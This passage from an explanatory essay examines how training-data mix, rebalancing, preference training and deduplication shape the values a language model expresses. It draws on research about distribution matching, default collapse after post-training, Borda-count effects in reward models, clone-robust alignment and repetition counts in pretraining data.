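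The bias in SigLIP shrank but didn't disappear. In one test, the model was given a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and had to pick, for example, the nurse. For the most lopsided occupation, the gap between how often it picked each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points. It still picked the favored gender about 65 percent of the time, down from 69.

### Shares, verdicts and side effects

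The cases differ in whether the curators changed how often a subject came up, what the data implied about it, or both.

| Case | How often the subject came up | What the data implied about it | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | Identity terms became more common | Fewer mentions came with a "toxic" label | None on the main tests |
| Delphi+ | Questions about identity became more common | Annotators corrected wrong answers | No clear harm |
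| DALL·E 2, filtering | Women became rarer relative to men | No deliberate change | Almost only male CEOs |
| DALL·E 2, reweighting | Both words returned to near their old frequencies | No deliberate change | None reported |
| CLIP, balancing | Men and women became equally common, and people rarer | Occupations became less tied to gender | Worse retrieval in the older models |

The toxicity classifier and Delphi+ showed the clearest improvements without a comparable loss elsewhere. In both cases, curators looked for the model's mistakes, such as harmless sentences that the classifier flagged or questions that Delphi answered badly, and used them to choose new examples with better labels. These results support finding and correcting a model's errors more than they support giving every subject an equal share of the data.

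The DALL·E 2 case comes closest to a pure change in frequency, and it supports the view that frequency alone can affect a model's output. But pictures of CEOs involve no conflict between values, so the effect is more like a change in how often a model mentions loyalty than a change in whether it ranks loyalty above honesty.

When rebalancing did harm, it was because it changed something the curators hadn't meant to change. OpenAI tried to remove sexual images and also removed a disproportionate number of images of women. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to equalize the numbers of men and women and ended up with fewer people in their data. Changing how often values appear in text could have similar side effects. If honesty came up mostly in texts about medicine and money, cutting the honesty texts by three quarters would leave the model with less to learn from about both subjects. A filter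 for violence might remove many stories about loyalty between soldiers but few about honesty at work.

Checking for such losses can be quick. OpenAI needed a few minutes to compare keyword frequencies in hundreds of millions of captions before and after filtering. Thinking of the right words to count is harder, especially for values that people rarely name.

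## Should a model's values match the distribution of values among people?

To judge whether a mix of data is right, a curator needs something to compare it with. One candidate is the people a model serves. If 70 percent of them would put honesty before kindness in some case, the model should do so 70 percent of the time. This is distribution matching, and the argument for it goes roughly like this:

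1. People disagree about values, and much of their disagreement is reasonable.
2. One model answers questions for a great many of them.
3. The people who prepare its data have no authority to re-rank everyone else's values.
4. So the model should reproduce the proportions in which people hold those values.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third appeals to people who worry about a few companies deciding what millions of people hear. Even if all three are true, the conclusion doesn't follow yet, because a model can respond to disagreement in other ways.

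### Other ways to handle disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes matching the distribution of people's values from presenting several views and from adopting whichever view a user asks for. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the differences with a made-up example about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In the example, half the residents want a broad expansion, 30 percent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 percent want no change.

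| Aim | What happens when 100 residents ask the model |
|---|---|
| One averaged answer | It recommends a broad expansion to all 100 |
| Distribution matching | It recommends a broad expansion to 50, exemptions to 30 and no change to 20 |
| Several views | It describes all three positions to everyone |
| Steering | It follows the priority each resident states, such as access for people with limited mobility |

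Ordinary preference training is closest to the first row. Sorensen and colleagues criticise it for fitting the average preference and treating disagreement as noise.

One common measure of how far a model is from matching is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the model's share of each answer and people's share:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|P_{\text{model}}(y)-P_{\text{people}}(y)\big|$$

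A perfect match scores 0. The averaged answer scores 0.5, because half of the model's answers would have to change.

A model that matches the distribution of values among people draws each answer at random from that distribution, so a resident who asks twice may get opposite recommendations. Sorensen and colleagues mainly recommend matching for tasks such as simulating a population or trying out a survey, and say the randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

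Steering seems to fit the third premise better than matching does, because it lets users rank their own values. Presenting several views also avoids choosing for them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to do this. Presenting several views risks false balance, where a fringe position gets as much room as a common one. To reduce that risk, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model could also state how much support each view has.

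A defender of matching can reply that models often have to act without asking. A summary has to emphasise something, and a model that books a trip has to pick a flight. When one model makes such choices for millions of people, proportional defaults at least prevent a single view from determining every choice.

### Matching people differs from preserving the data

To match a model's values to those of a particular population, a curator would usually have to change the mix of training text rather than keep its natural frequencies. Sorensen and colleagues point out that pretraining encourages a model to give each response about as often as the writers of its training text did. But those writers aren't a fair sample of the population, and reporting bias distorts what they write about. One method Sorensen and colleagues suggest is to add more text from the target population.

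The curator also has to decide whether to match how often people mention each value or how often they choose it when values conflict. A model could mention honesty and kindness as often as people do, yet put honesty first every time the two conflict.

An overall match in conflict outcomes can mislead too. Honesty might win 70 percent of judgments because 70 percent of people always put it first, or because everyone puts it first in the same 70 percent of cases. If everyone agrees on every case, a model that chose honesty at random 70 percent of the time would match the overall rate but contradict everyone in 42 percent of cases. So the model's judgments have to be compared with people's case by case.

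### The gap between models and people

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, made that comparison with 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One poster asked whether it was okay not to pay for a brother's graduate school. Commenters gave an average of 32 verdicts per dilemma, with reasons. The researchers collected the same number of verdicts from language models and compared the shares of human and model verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable.

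The best single models were off by an average of 25 percentage points, and pooling the answers of ten models reduced the gap to 22. Models did well where people agreed, but even the pooled answers were off by about 30 points where people were almost evenly split. This was because models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

Russo and colleagues also sorted the reasons into 60 values. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the models' top ten made up 81.6 percent of their mentions, while people's top ten made up only 35.2 percent of theirs. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5 percent of people's. The effect resembles that of a sampling exponent above 1, which makes common values even more common. In this case, matching these commenters would require flattening the distribution of values a model expresses.

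To narrow the gap, the researchers used a prompting method with four steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's reasons.
2. Adjust those shares for each topic, since different values come up in different kinds of dilemma.
3. For every verdict needed, draw a few values at random from the topic's shares and give each a weight.
4. Ask the model to judge the dilemma using those values, and collect the verdicts.

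The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, a reported improvement of 64.3 percent. It fell from 31 points to 5 in the most divided cases and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas.

The drawn values didn't specify a verdict, so the mix of values the model considered seems to have affected its judgments. Randomness alone probably doesn't explain the result. Any random variation in the prompt could break up a run of identical verdicts, which would help most where people are evenly split, but the method brought no improvement when the researchers drew from six broad moral categories instead of 60 specific values.

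The method only changes what a model considers while answering, so it can't show that training on the same proportions would work as well. The commenters all come from one English-language forum. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and o1, are far behind today's best.

The researchers also tried merging several draws into one answer that covered a range of views. In a comparison with ordinary answers, 100 people found the merged answers more pluralistic but preferred them only 51.6 percent of the time.

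### Training on survey answers

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, turned survey answers into training data. They used the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries, and drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries to reflect that country's mix of age, sex and education. Of 59 groups of questions, they kept the 41 about what people ought to do and dropped the rest, such as those about whether elections are fair.

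For each respondent and group of questions, a language model wrote realistic requests for advice, each with one answer that fitted the respondent's views and one that didn't. For someone who rated family far above leisure, it might write a question about missing a holiday for a cousin's wedding, with "go to the wedding" as the preferred answer. This produced about 500,000 preference examples.

The researchers used DPO to train a separate version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each of five countries. They tested these models on 900 dilemmas from a different framework, which scores cultures from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, such as how much they value planning ahead. The training reduced the average error against the country's scores by between 15.7 percent for Japan and 27.7 percent for India. Just telling the model which country the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3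 percent.

Evaluators in India and Japan also noticed the difference, picking the trained model's answer as more typical of their country's values 72 and 71 percent of the time, respectively. In Brazil the figure was 58 percent, which could be due to chance.

These tests all measure distance from a national average. If half a country's people scored 1 on some dimension and the other half scored 7, a model that always scored 4 would get a perfect result while matching nobody. The training data preserved most of the variety among respondents within each country, but the tests don't show whether the models learned it.

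The trained models also kept only about 18 percent of the variation between countries' scores. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data kept 30 percent, so at least some of the loss came from the training method. A curator can therefore get the proportions right in the data and still end up with models that are too similar.

### Why post-training narrows a model's views

Sorensen and colleagues found early signs of this narrowing when they compared several models' answers to survey questions before and after post-training. The distance between the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's answers and Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 is a perfect match. All the other models they tested on these questions also moved away from people's answers, though GPT-3 barely did.

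Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain how a small majority can turn into near-unanimity. Many forms of preference training, including PPO and DPO, balance reward against a penalty for straying from the starting point. If answers from one view earn Δ more reward than answers from another, the best the model can do under this objective is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

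where p₀ is the first view's share before training, p is its share afterwards, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Suppose 55 percent of annotators prefer an individualist answer to a collectivist one, and the model starts out evenly split. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that majority implies a reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

| β | Individualist answers after training |
|---|---|
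| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

The model matches the annotators only when the penalty strength β is 1. With a weaker penalty, the view held by 45 percent of annotators nearly disappears, although the training data represented it accurately.

Dierking and colleagues use the term "default collapse" for a model's answers to neutral questions concentrating on one view. To study it, they trained three models to favor one side of each of six cultural disagreements, including individualism versus collectivism. Early in the first pass through the data, the models already chose the trained side on almost all new questions, even on topics absent from the training data.

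This effect is expected from one-sided training. More worryingly, with further training, the models also got worse at arguing or choosing answers from the other side's perspective when a prompt told them to. On most of the questions where they failed to do this, they could no longer tell which of two answers expressed the requested view.

The loss was largely reversible. The researchers briefly trained the collapsed Llama models to identify which answer expressed which view. Success at both identifying and following a requested view rose from near zero to over 90 percent, while the models mostly kept their one-sided defaults. Some of this gain may come from the similar wording of the two tasks. But the result weakens the case for matching, because it suggests that a model with a lopsided default can still serve people who disagree with it, as long as they say what they want.

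For developers who do want to control the default, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target share for each view, and training penalises the model for departing from it. In theory, a view s ends up with a share

$$p(s)\;\propto\;p_{\text{reward}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where p_reward is its share after ordinary preference training, q is the target, and α runs from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. With the 98 percent from the table and a target of 55, the individualist share is about 89 percent at α = 0.5 and 64 percent at α = 0.9.

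In two preliminary tests, the method moved a model closer to its target on one disagreement, while preference training pushed it to one side of another disagreement. In practice, the method pools answers across all relevant prompts, so a model could meet a target of 55 percent individualist answers by always being individualist about work and always collectivist about family. The researchers defend pooling because they care about how often each view comes up across all conversations, not whether repeated answers to one question vary. But pooling doesn't ensure that the answers to each question match the target, and the developer still has to choose that target.

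### Popular norms can be wrong

A model that perfectly matched the distribution of people's values might still copy bad ones. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) made this objection to Delphi, a model trained on crowdworkers' moral judgments, in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They point out that the average of many guesses can come very close to the weight of an ox, which anyone can check on a scale, but that moral questions have no such check. In parts of Europe, most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could learn those views.

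A fact about what people believe doesn't establish what anyone should do, a problem philosophers call the gap between "is" and "ought." Neuman (2026) writes in *Justice After Identity* that "twenty trillion tokens cannot turn an 'is' into an 'ought.'"

Delphi's creators gave two main replies. The first is that describing moral views isn't endorsing them. Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views since 1981 without telling anyone to adopt them. The comparison works for a model that reports "most people here disapprove", but much less well for one that answers "it's wrong", which a user will naturally take as advice. Talat and colleagues argue that a moral verdict is always a prescription, whatever the model's makers intend, and a model that applies distribution matching to advice is giving verdicts.

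The second reply is that moral thinking has to start somewhere. Talat and colleagues had argued that conflicting judgments can't yield a coherent moral framework. Jiang and colleagues answer that philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They follow John Rawls, who thought ethics should work "from both ends", revising some principles to fit common judgments and rejecting some common judgments as unjust. This is a good reason to collect people's judgments, but it doesn't support reproducing them in proportion to how common they are, since Rawls's method requires rejecting some of them.

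Defenders of matching can reply that it never treats the majority as right. The "tyranny of the mean" that Talat and colleagues describe is a problem for a model that gives everyone the average verdict. They argue that moral progress depends on dissent, and a matched model would voice dissent. If trained on American opinion in 1850, it would sometimes have condemned slavery, while a model that followed the majority might never have. But the matched model would have defended slavery the rest of the time, and the people it advised would have had no way to argue with it.

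Sorensen and colleagues accept that a matched model would express harmful opinions as often as people do, and they suggest limiting it to reasonable answers. That limit is sensible, but whoever sets it overrules part of the population, and under the third premise nobody has the authority to do that.

Agarwal and colleagues set no limit on which values a model should match. If a respondent thought bribery was justifiable, or that men had more right to a job than women, their pipeline generated training examples defending that view. They leave it to others to decide how to handle such values. But the trained models hardly moved towards their countries' averages on gender equality. The researchers suspect that the base model's earlier safety training interfered, which would mean that a limit was already in place.

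### What matching does to minorities

If 1 percent of people hold a view, a model that matches this distribution expresses it in one answer out of 100, which is more often than a model that always sides with the majority would. But someone who shares the view will almost never hear it unless they ask for it, and a small error in the match can remove it altogether.

Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people split 70, 20 and 10 percent among three answers, while a model gives those answers 70, 30 and 0 percent of the time. The total variation distance is only 0.1, which looks like a good match, but the model never gives the answer that 10 percent of people chose.

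An accurate total can also hide errors about everyone. In another of their examples, two groups of equal size disagree, and the model gets both backwards:

| | People who choose A | Model's answers for that group |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% |
| Second group | 20% | 80% |
| Both together | 50% | 50% |

Defenders of matching can fix this by requiring a match within each group. But smaller groups have fewer people to measure. *PLURAL* has 100 respondents per country, and even a random sample of that size has a 37 percent chance of including nobody who holds a view shared by 1 percent of the population.

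Giving every view the same weight would protect small groups, much as flattening protects rare values. But as with lists of values, the result depends on how finely the curator divides the views. In the car-free streets example, each of the three positions would get a third of the answers. If the curator split "exemptions" into exemptions for disabled residents and exemptions for deliveries, there would be four positions, and exemptions would get half the answers even though no resident had changed their mind.

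### Whose proportions?

"Match the population" also doesn't specify which population. Asked whether men have more right to a job than women, a model would give different answers depending on whether it matched the user's country, the whole world or its own paying customers. Sorensen and colleagues raise this problem for general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which have no obvious population to match.

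After choosing a population, the curator has to decide how to weight its members. Neuman asks whether voices should count according to population, vulnerability, expertise, past exclusion or equal representation, and argues that no answer is neutral. *PLURAL* has 100 respondents from India and 100 from Zimbabwe, although India has more than 80 times as many people. This causes no trouble while each country has its own model, but in a single model trained on all the data, each Zimbabwean would count more than 80 times as much as each Indian. Weighting by population would leave Zimbabwe with very little influence.

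The same objection applies to giving every value equal coverage and to leaving the data alone. Neuman points out that affluent and well-connected people produce and preserve more documents than others do, and that English has a privileged place in many collections. A curator who keeps the natural frequencies also preserves these imbalances.

Choosing whose values a model should match is a value judgment, but some value judgments leave less room for abuse than others. Deciding who may vote is also a value judgment, and that doesn't make elections arbitrary. A company that commits in advance to a published survey can't quietly promote the values its staff prefer. Outsiders can check whether its model matches the survey, which is much easier than checking a company that sets the weight of every value by hand.

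This is a real advantage, but the developer still has a good deal of discretion because it picks the survey, the questions and the limits on acceptable answers. Talat and colleagues would also want people to be able to contest the model's norms, and Neuman would want those affected to take part in the institutions that act on its advice. A survey records what people thought when they answered, but doesn't let them object to how the developer uses their answers.

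## Should a view that appears more often in the data count for more?

A survey counts each respondent once, but training data can include one person's essay hundreds of times and a view held by thousands of people only once. Whether repetition should give a view more weight depends on where the repetition came from, and the usual training methods don't account for that.

### How preference training combines people who disagree

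Preference training usually fits one score per answer, using the Bradley–Terry model. That works well if all annotators want the same thing and make occasional mistakes. If they want different things, a single score can't represent them all, and the fitting procedure has to combine their views somehow.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when judgments depend on "hidden context", the scores a model learns from them rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the model, such as who the annotator is. An answer's Borda count here is its average win rate against the other answers.

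Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies the theory of voting to AI, give a short proof. When the scores r fit the data as well as possible, adjusting any one of them no longer helps. This happens only if each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\text{ beats }z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

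Here z is an answer drawn at random from the pool. The right side increases with an answer's score, so the answer with the higher average win rate must have the higher score.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random from one pool, and a model that can give each answer any score without affecting the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best solution. Real reward models can't score each answer independently, because one network scores them all. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. So the Borda result describes real training only approximately.

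A high average win rate also doesn't guarantee a large benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, and ask whether it should mention a grant for low-income families. Suppose 80 of 100 users are well off and lose 1 unit each because the information is a slight nuisance, while the other 20 gain 50 units each. Mentioning the grant brings a net gain of 920 units but loses 80 percent of the comparisons. No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because they show which answer each user prefers but not by how much. Borda count does rank answers by their average benefit if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer.

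The researchers also tested a case where the hidden context was which instructions the annotators had followed. In HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher on 4 percent of jailbreak prompts, compared with 52 percent for one trained only on the helpfulness data and 25 percent for one trained on both. When the researchers had a model predict a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the low end of the range, the rate fell to 13 percent. That model judged helpfulness about as well as the standard model trained on both sets of data.

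### A copy can change the winner

Average win rates depend on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose someone's friend wants them to lie to the boss, and annotators compare three pieces of advice. Answer A is to refuse, B is to stay out of it, and C is to cover for the friend. A beats B 60 percent of the time and ties with C, while B beats C 65 percent of the time. The table shows the sum of each answer's win rates against the others.

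| Pool of answers | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 | 0.40 + 0.65 = 1.05 |
| A, B, C and a copy of C | 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.60 | 0.40 + 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.70 |
| The same four, with C and its copy at half weight | 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.10 | 0.40 + 0.325 + 0.325 = 1.05 |

View A leads until someone copies view C, and then B leads, although nobody has changed their mind. B does better against C than A does, so a second C helps B more, while C itself is still last. Giving C and its copy half weight each puts A back in front.

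Some developers first record only which answer in each pair the majority prefers. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. If a tie counts as half a win, A leads B by 1.5 to 1 in the original pool. Adding one copy of C ties them at 2 to 2, and adding a second puts B ahead by 3 to 2.5. So the reversal still happens under the Copeland rule, but it takes one more copy of C than under Borda count.

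### Making preference training robust to near-copies

Language models write most of the answers that annotators compare, and they tend to repeat the same few ideas in different words, so many of the answers are near-copies. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call these answers approximate clones and propose a training method that the clones don't distort.

Their definition treats answers as points in a space where similar answers are close together. A method is robust if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one has two effects:

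- The new answer and its neighbour get scores within δ of each other.
- No existing answer's score changes by more than δ.

The standard method fails this test even with an exact copy. In the proof, three groups making up 40, 30 and 30 percent of a population each rank three answers differently. The first answer leads the second by 1.59 to 1.50 (these totals count an answer as tying with itself). When a copy of the third answer is added, the second leads the first by 2.14 to 2.04. A curator can merge exact copies beforehand, but near-copies are harder to handle because there's no obvious point at which two answers become different.

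The alternative gives each answer a weight w, which is the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,P(x\text{ beats }y)\,\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large scores. Suppose the possible answers fill a square, and the data has answers at three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside the last one leaves the first two at 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy and its neighbour get 0.395 and 0.025, or 0.42 together. The split between them is lopsided, but their combined weight has hardly changed.

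Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to near-copies if every annotator values similar answers similarly. Formally, the difference between an annotator's rewards for two answers can't exceed some constant times the distance between those answers. The proof also requires that the data include comparisons of every pair of answers and reflect the population's true win rates. In practice, a newly generated answer often appears in only one comparison, so they suggest grouping similar answers first to give each group more comparisons.

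They tried the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also judged them, playing three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average score, but after near-copies were added, descriptions about art did. With the weighted method, adding near-copies barely changed the averages. They designed the example to expose the problem, and say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

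### Flattening the space of answers

The weighted method is a kind of flattening. Procaccia and colleagues explain that it approximates what standard training would do if the data covered the whole space of possible answers evenly. An answer with no close neighbours therefore gets a large weight, whether it is a neglected insight or just odd.

Suppose advice runs along a line from 0 (blunt) to 1 (gentle), and the data has answers at 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90. Their weights are 0.125, 0.05, 0.375 and 0.45, so the one gentle answer counts for almost as much as the three blunt ones together.

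The weights also depend on how a developer measures the distance between answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to that measure, so the developer still has to decide when two answers count as close. This decision matters a great deal for moral advice, where "You should tell her" and "you shouldn't tell her" share nearly all their words. A measure that puts them close together would break the assumption that people value similar answers similarly.

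Another approach, the maximal lottery, doesn't use scores. It picks answers at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other mix of answers would beat it on average. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

### Ten reposts or ten supporters?

In preference data, the answers are like candidates in an election, and the annotators' choices are like votes. The weighted method stops near-copies of an answer from changing the result, but it doesn't change the votes. If more annotators start to prefer covering for the friend, C's win rates rise and so does its score. So someone who thinks popular views should count for more, perhaps because a model ought to match its population, can still ignore near-copies.

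Pretraining text doesn't separate views from evidence of support for them, because an essay both presents a view and suggests that somebody holds it. Ten reposts of one essay about loyalty show that its author held the view and perhaps that some of the reposters liked it, though a program may have done the copying. Ten people who reach the same view on their own are better evidence of support.

Text similarity can't reliably distinguish independent agreement from copying. A measure of meaning may group ten independent essays as tightly as ten paraphrases of one essay. A measure of wording catches word-for-word reposts but misses paraphrases, and it can wrongly flag a proverb as copied when ten people used it independently.

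Large models may also treat the two cases more alike than small ones do. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi et al., 2026) compared how training on 1,000 web documents, and on translated or slightly altered versions of them, would change a model's parameters. In weaker models, the changes depended mostly on surface features such as language. In more capable models, a document and its translation moved the parameters in increasingly similar directions.

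Their theory estimates how much independent information n texts provide:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

ρ is the share of a text's effect that comes from its meaning rather than its wording. Ten versions of one essay are equivalent to about 5.3 independent texts if ρ is 0.1, but only 1.1 if ρ is 0.9. The repeats can still influence the model because they push it in the same direction ten times, even though they add almost no new information. Independent essays would usually give different reasons and examples, so they should provide more information than translations, but Kazdan and colleagues didn't test that.

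Synthetic text may be especially repetitive. As a collection grows, each document's nearest neighbour becomes more similar to it, and beyond a certain size this happens faster than the earlier trend would suggest. Kazdan and colleagues found that in a fully synthetic collection, the change came at about a tenth of that size. So a curator who orders 24,900 new stories about loyalty may get many that are effectively repeats for a large model. A small test model might not reveal the problem, because when the researchers trained models on limited pools of documents, repetition did little harm to the smallest models and increasingly more to larger ones.

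### What curators do with repetition counts

Curators usually remove duplicates from pretraining text, because repeats waste computation and increase memorisation. A common tool, MinHash, estimates how many short word sequences two documents share, and the curator keeps one document from each group of similar ones. Keeping one per group is like setting the sampling exponent to 0 for documents, since every group ends up with a count of one. Removing duplicates can also accidentally change each value's share of the data. If 60 of 100 loyalty texts are reposts and the honesty texts are all distinct, it cuts the number of loyalty texts by more than half and leaves the number of honesty texts unchanged.

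Some curators think deduplication discards useful information. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) suggests that too much of it removes signals in the "natural frequency of documents". Its pipeline records how often each document occurred and uses that count as one of several signs of quality. *SoftDedup* (2024) is more cautious. It accepts that some repetition can help but argues that the repetition should come from careful selection rather than accidental duplication.

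In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested whether the benefit comes from the copies or the counts. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens selected in different ways from a filtered web dataset.

| Selection method | Average on 22 tasks | Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of duplicates whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
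| Remove duplicates, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random from everything | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Keep one copy of each document with at least seven duplicates | 45.8 | 40.0 |

The first method preserved the original pattern of repetition and did worst. The last two, which did best, favour documents that had many copies but put few of those copies in the training data. In this dataset, then, the number of copies helped identify good text, but training on many copies of the same document did harm.

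Other evidence suggests that the benefit doesn't extend to the most common documents. *BaichuanSEED* (2024) reports that web pages that appeared more often were more likely to harm a model. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection covering more than 1,000 languages, found that in most of the languages checked, its quality filters removed a larger share of the documents that appeared only once, and of those that appeared most often, than of those in between.

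That pattern matters for how curators restore repetition after removing duplicates. *FineWeb2* repeated documents up to ten times if their level of duplication had the lowest removal rate, and didn't repeat those at levels with above-average rates. This generally improved the models. *TxT360* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) also restored some repetition, and reports that its corpus beat FineWeb, an earlier English collection, on several measures. But its weights rose with the number of duplicates, from 3 repeats for documents with a few to 10 for those with over 1,000. *FineWeb2* criticises this for favouring the most duplicated documents, which tend to be worse.

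The newest work applies similar reasoning to passages within documents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, observe that long identical passages are usually templates or direct copies, while people can write the same short phrase independently. Their rule sets the number of copies to keep, T, from the number found, C, and the passage's length in characters, L:

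$$T=\Big\lceil 1+\big(C\cdot 0.97^{\,C-1}-1\big)\cdot\max\big(0,\,1-L/512\big)\Big\rceil$$

| Copies found | Kept at 150 characters | Kept at 400 characters | Kept at 512 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 33 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The actual number can be higher, because the method doesn't delete passages shorter than 100 characters. Models trained on the resulting data averaged 52.9 on eight tests, compared with 52.1 when the researchers kept one copy of every passage and 51.9 with no deduplication. An older method that also leaves some copies scored 52.8, so the exact rule may not matter much.

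All these scores measure general ability. None of the studies tested whether keeping or removing repeats changes how a model ranks honesty and loyalty. Fang and colleagues also warn that repeating or resampling data can contribute to bias.

### Counting people instead of copies

Even an accurate repetition count doesn't measure how many people hold a view. Fang and colleagues found that duplicates made up 33 percent of one version of their dataset, but 83 percent of a version built from 20 times as many web crawl files. So the count partly measures how much crawling someone did. The sample record in LLM360's *TxT360* documentation is a blog post about LG televisions, with 166 copies from 57 separate crawls. Many of these may be the same page, saved again each time a crawler returned.

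A better measure would count distinct authors, or at least distinct websites. The *TxT360* records give the number of copies and the crawls they came from, but not who wrote or reposted them, and much web text has no identifiable author. Preference datasets are easier to fix because the collector can record which annotator cast each vote. A curator could then limit each person's contribution while still giving more weight to views with more supporters.

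Counting authors doesn't guarantee that their views are independent either. Ten people may defend loyalty in their own words after reading the same newspaper column. A curator who gives each of them full weight is partly counting the column ten times, but one who counts them as a single view loses the information that ten readers found the column convincing.
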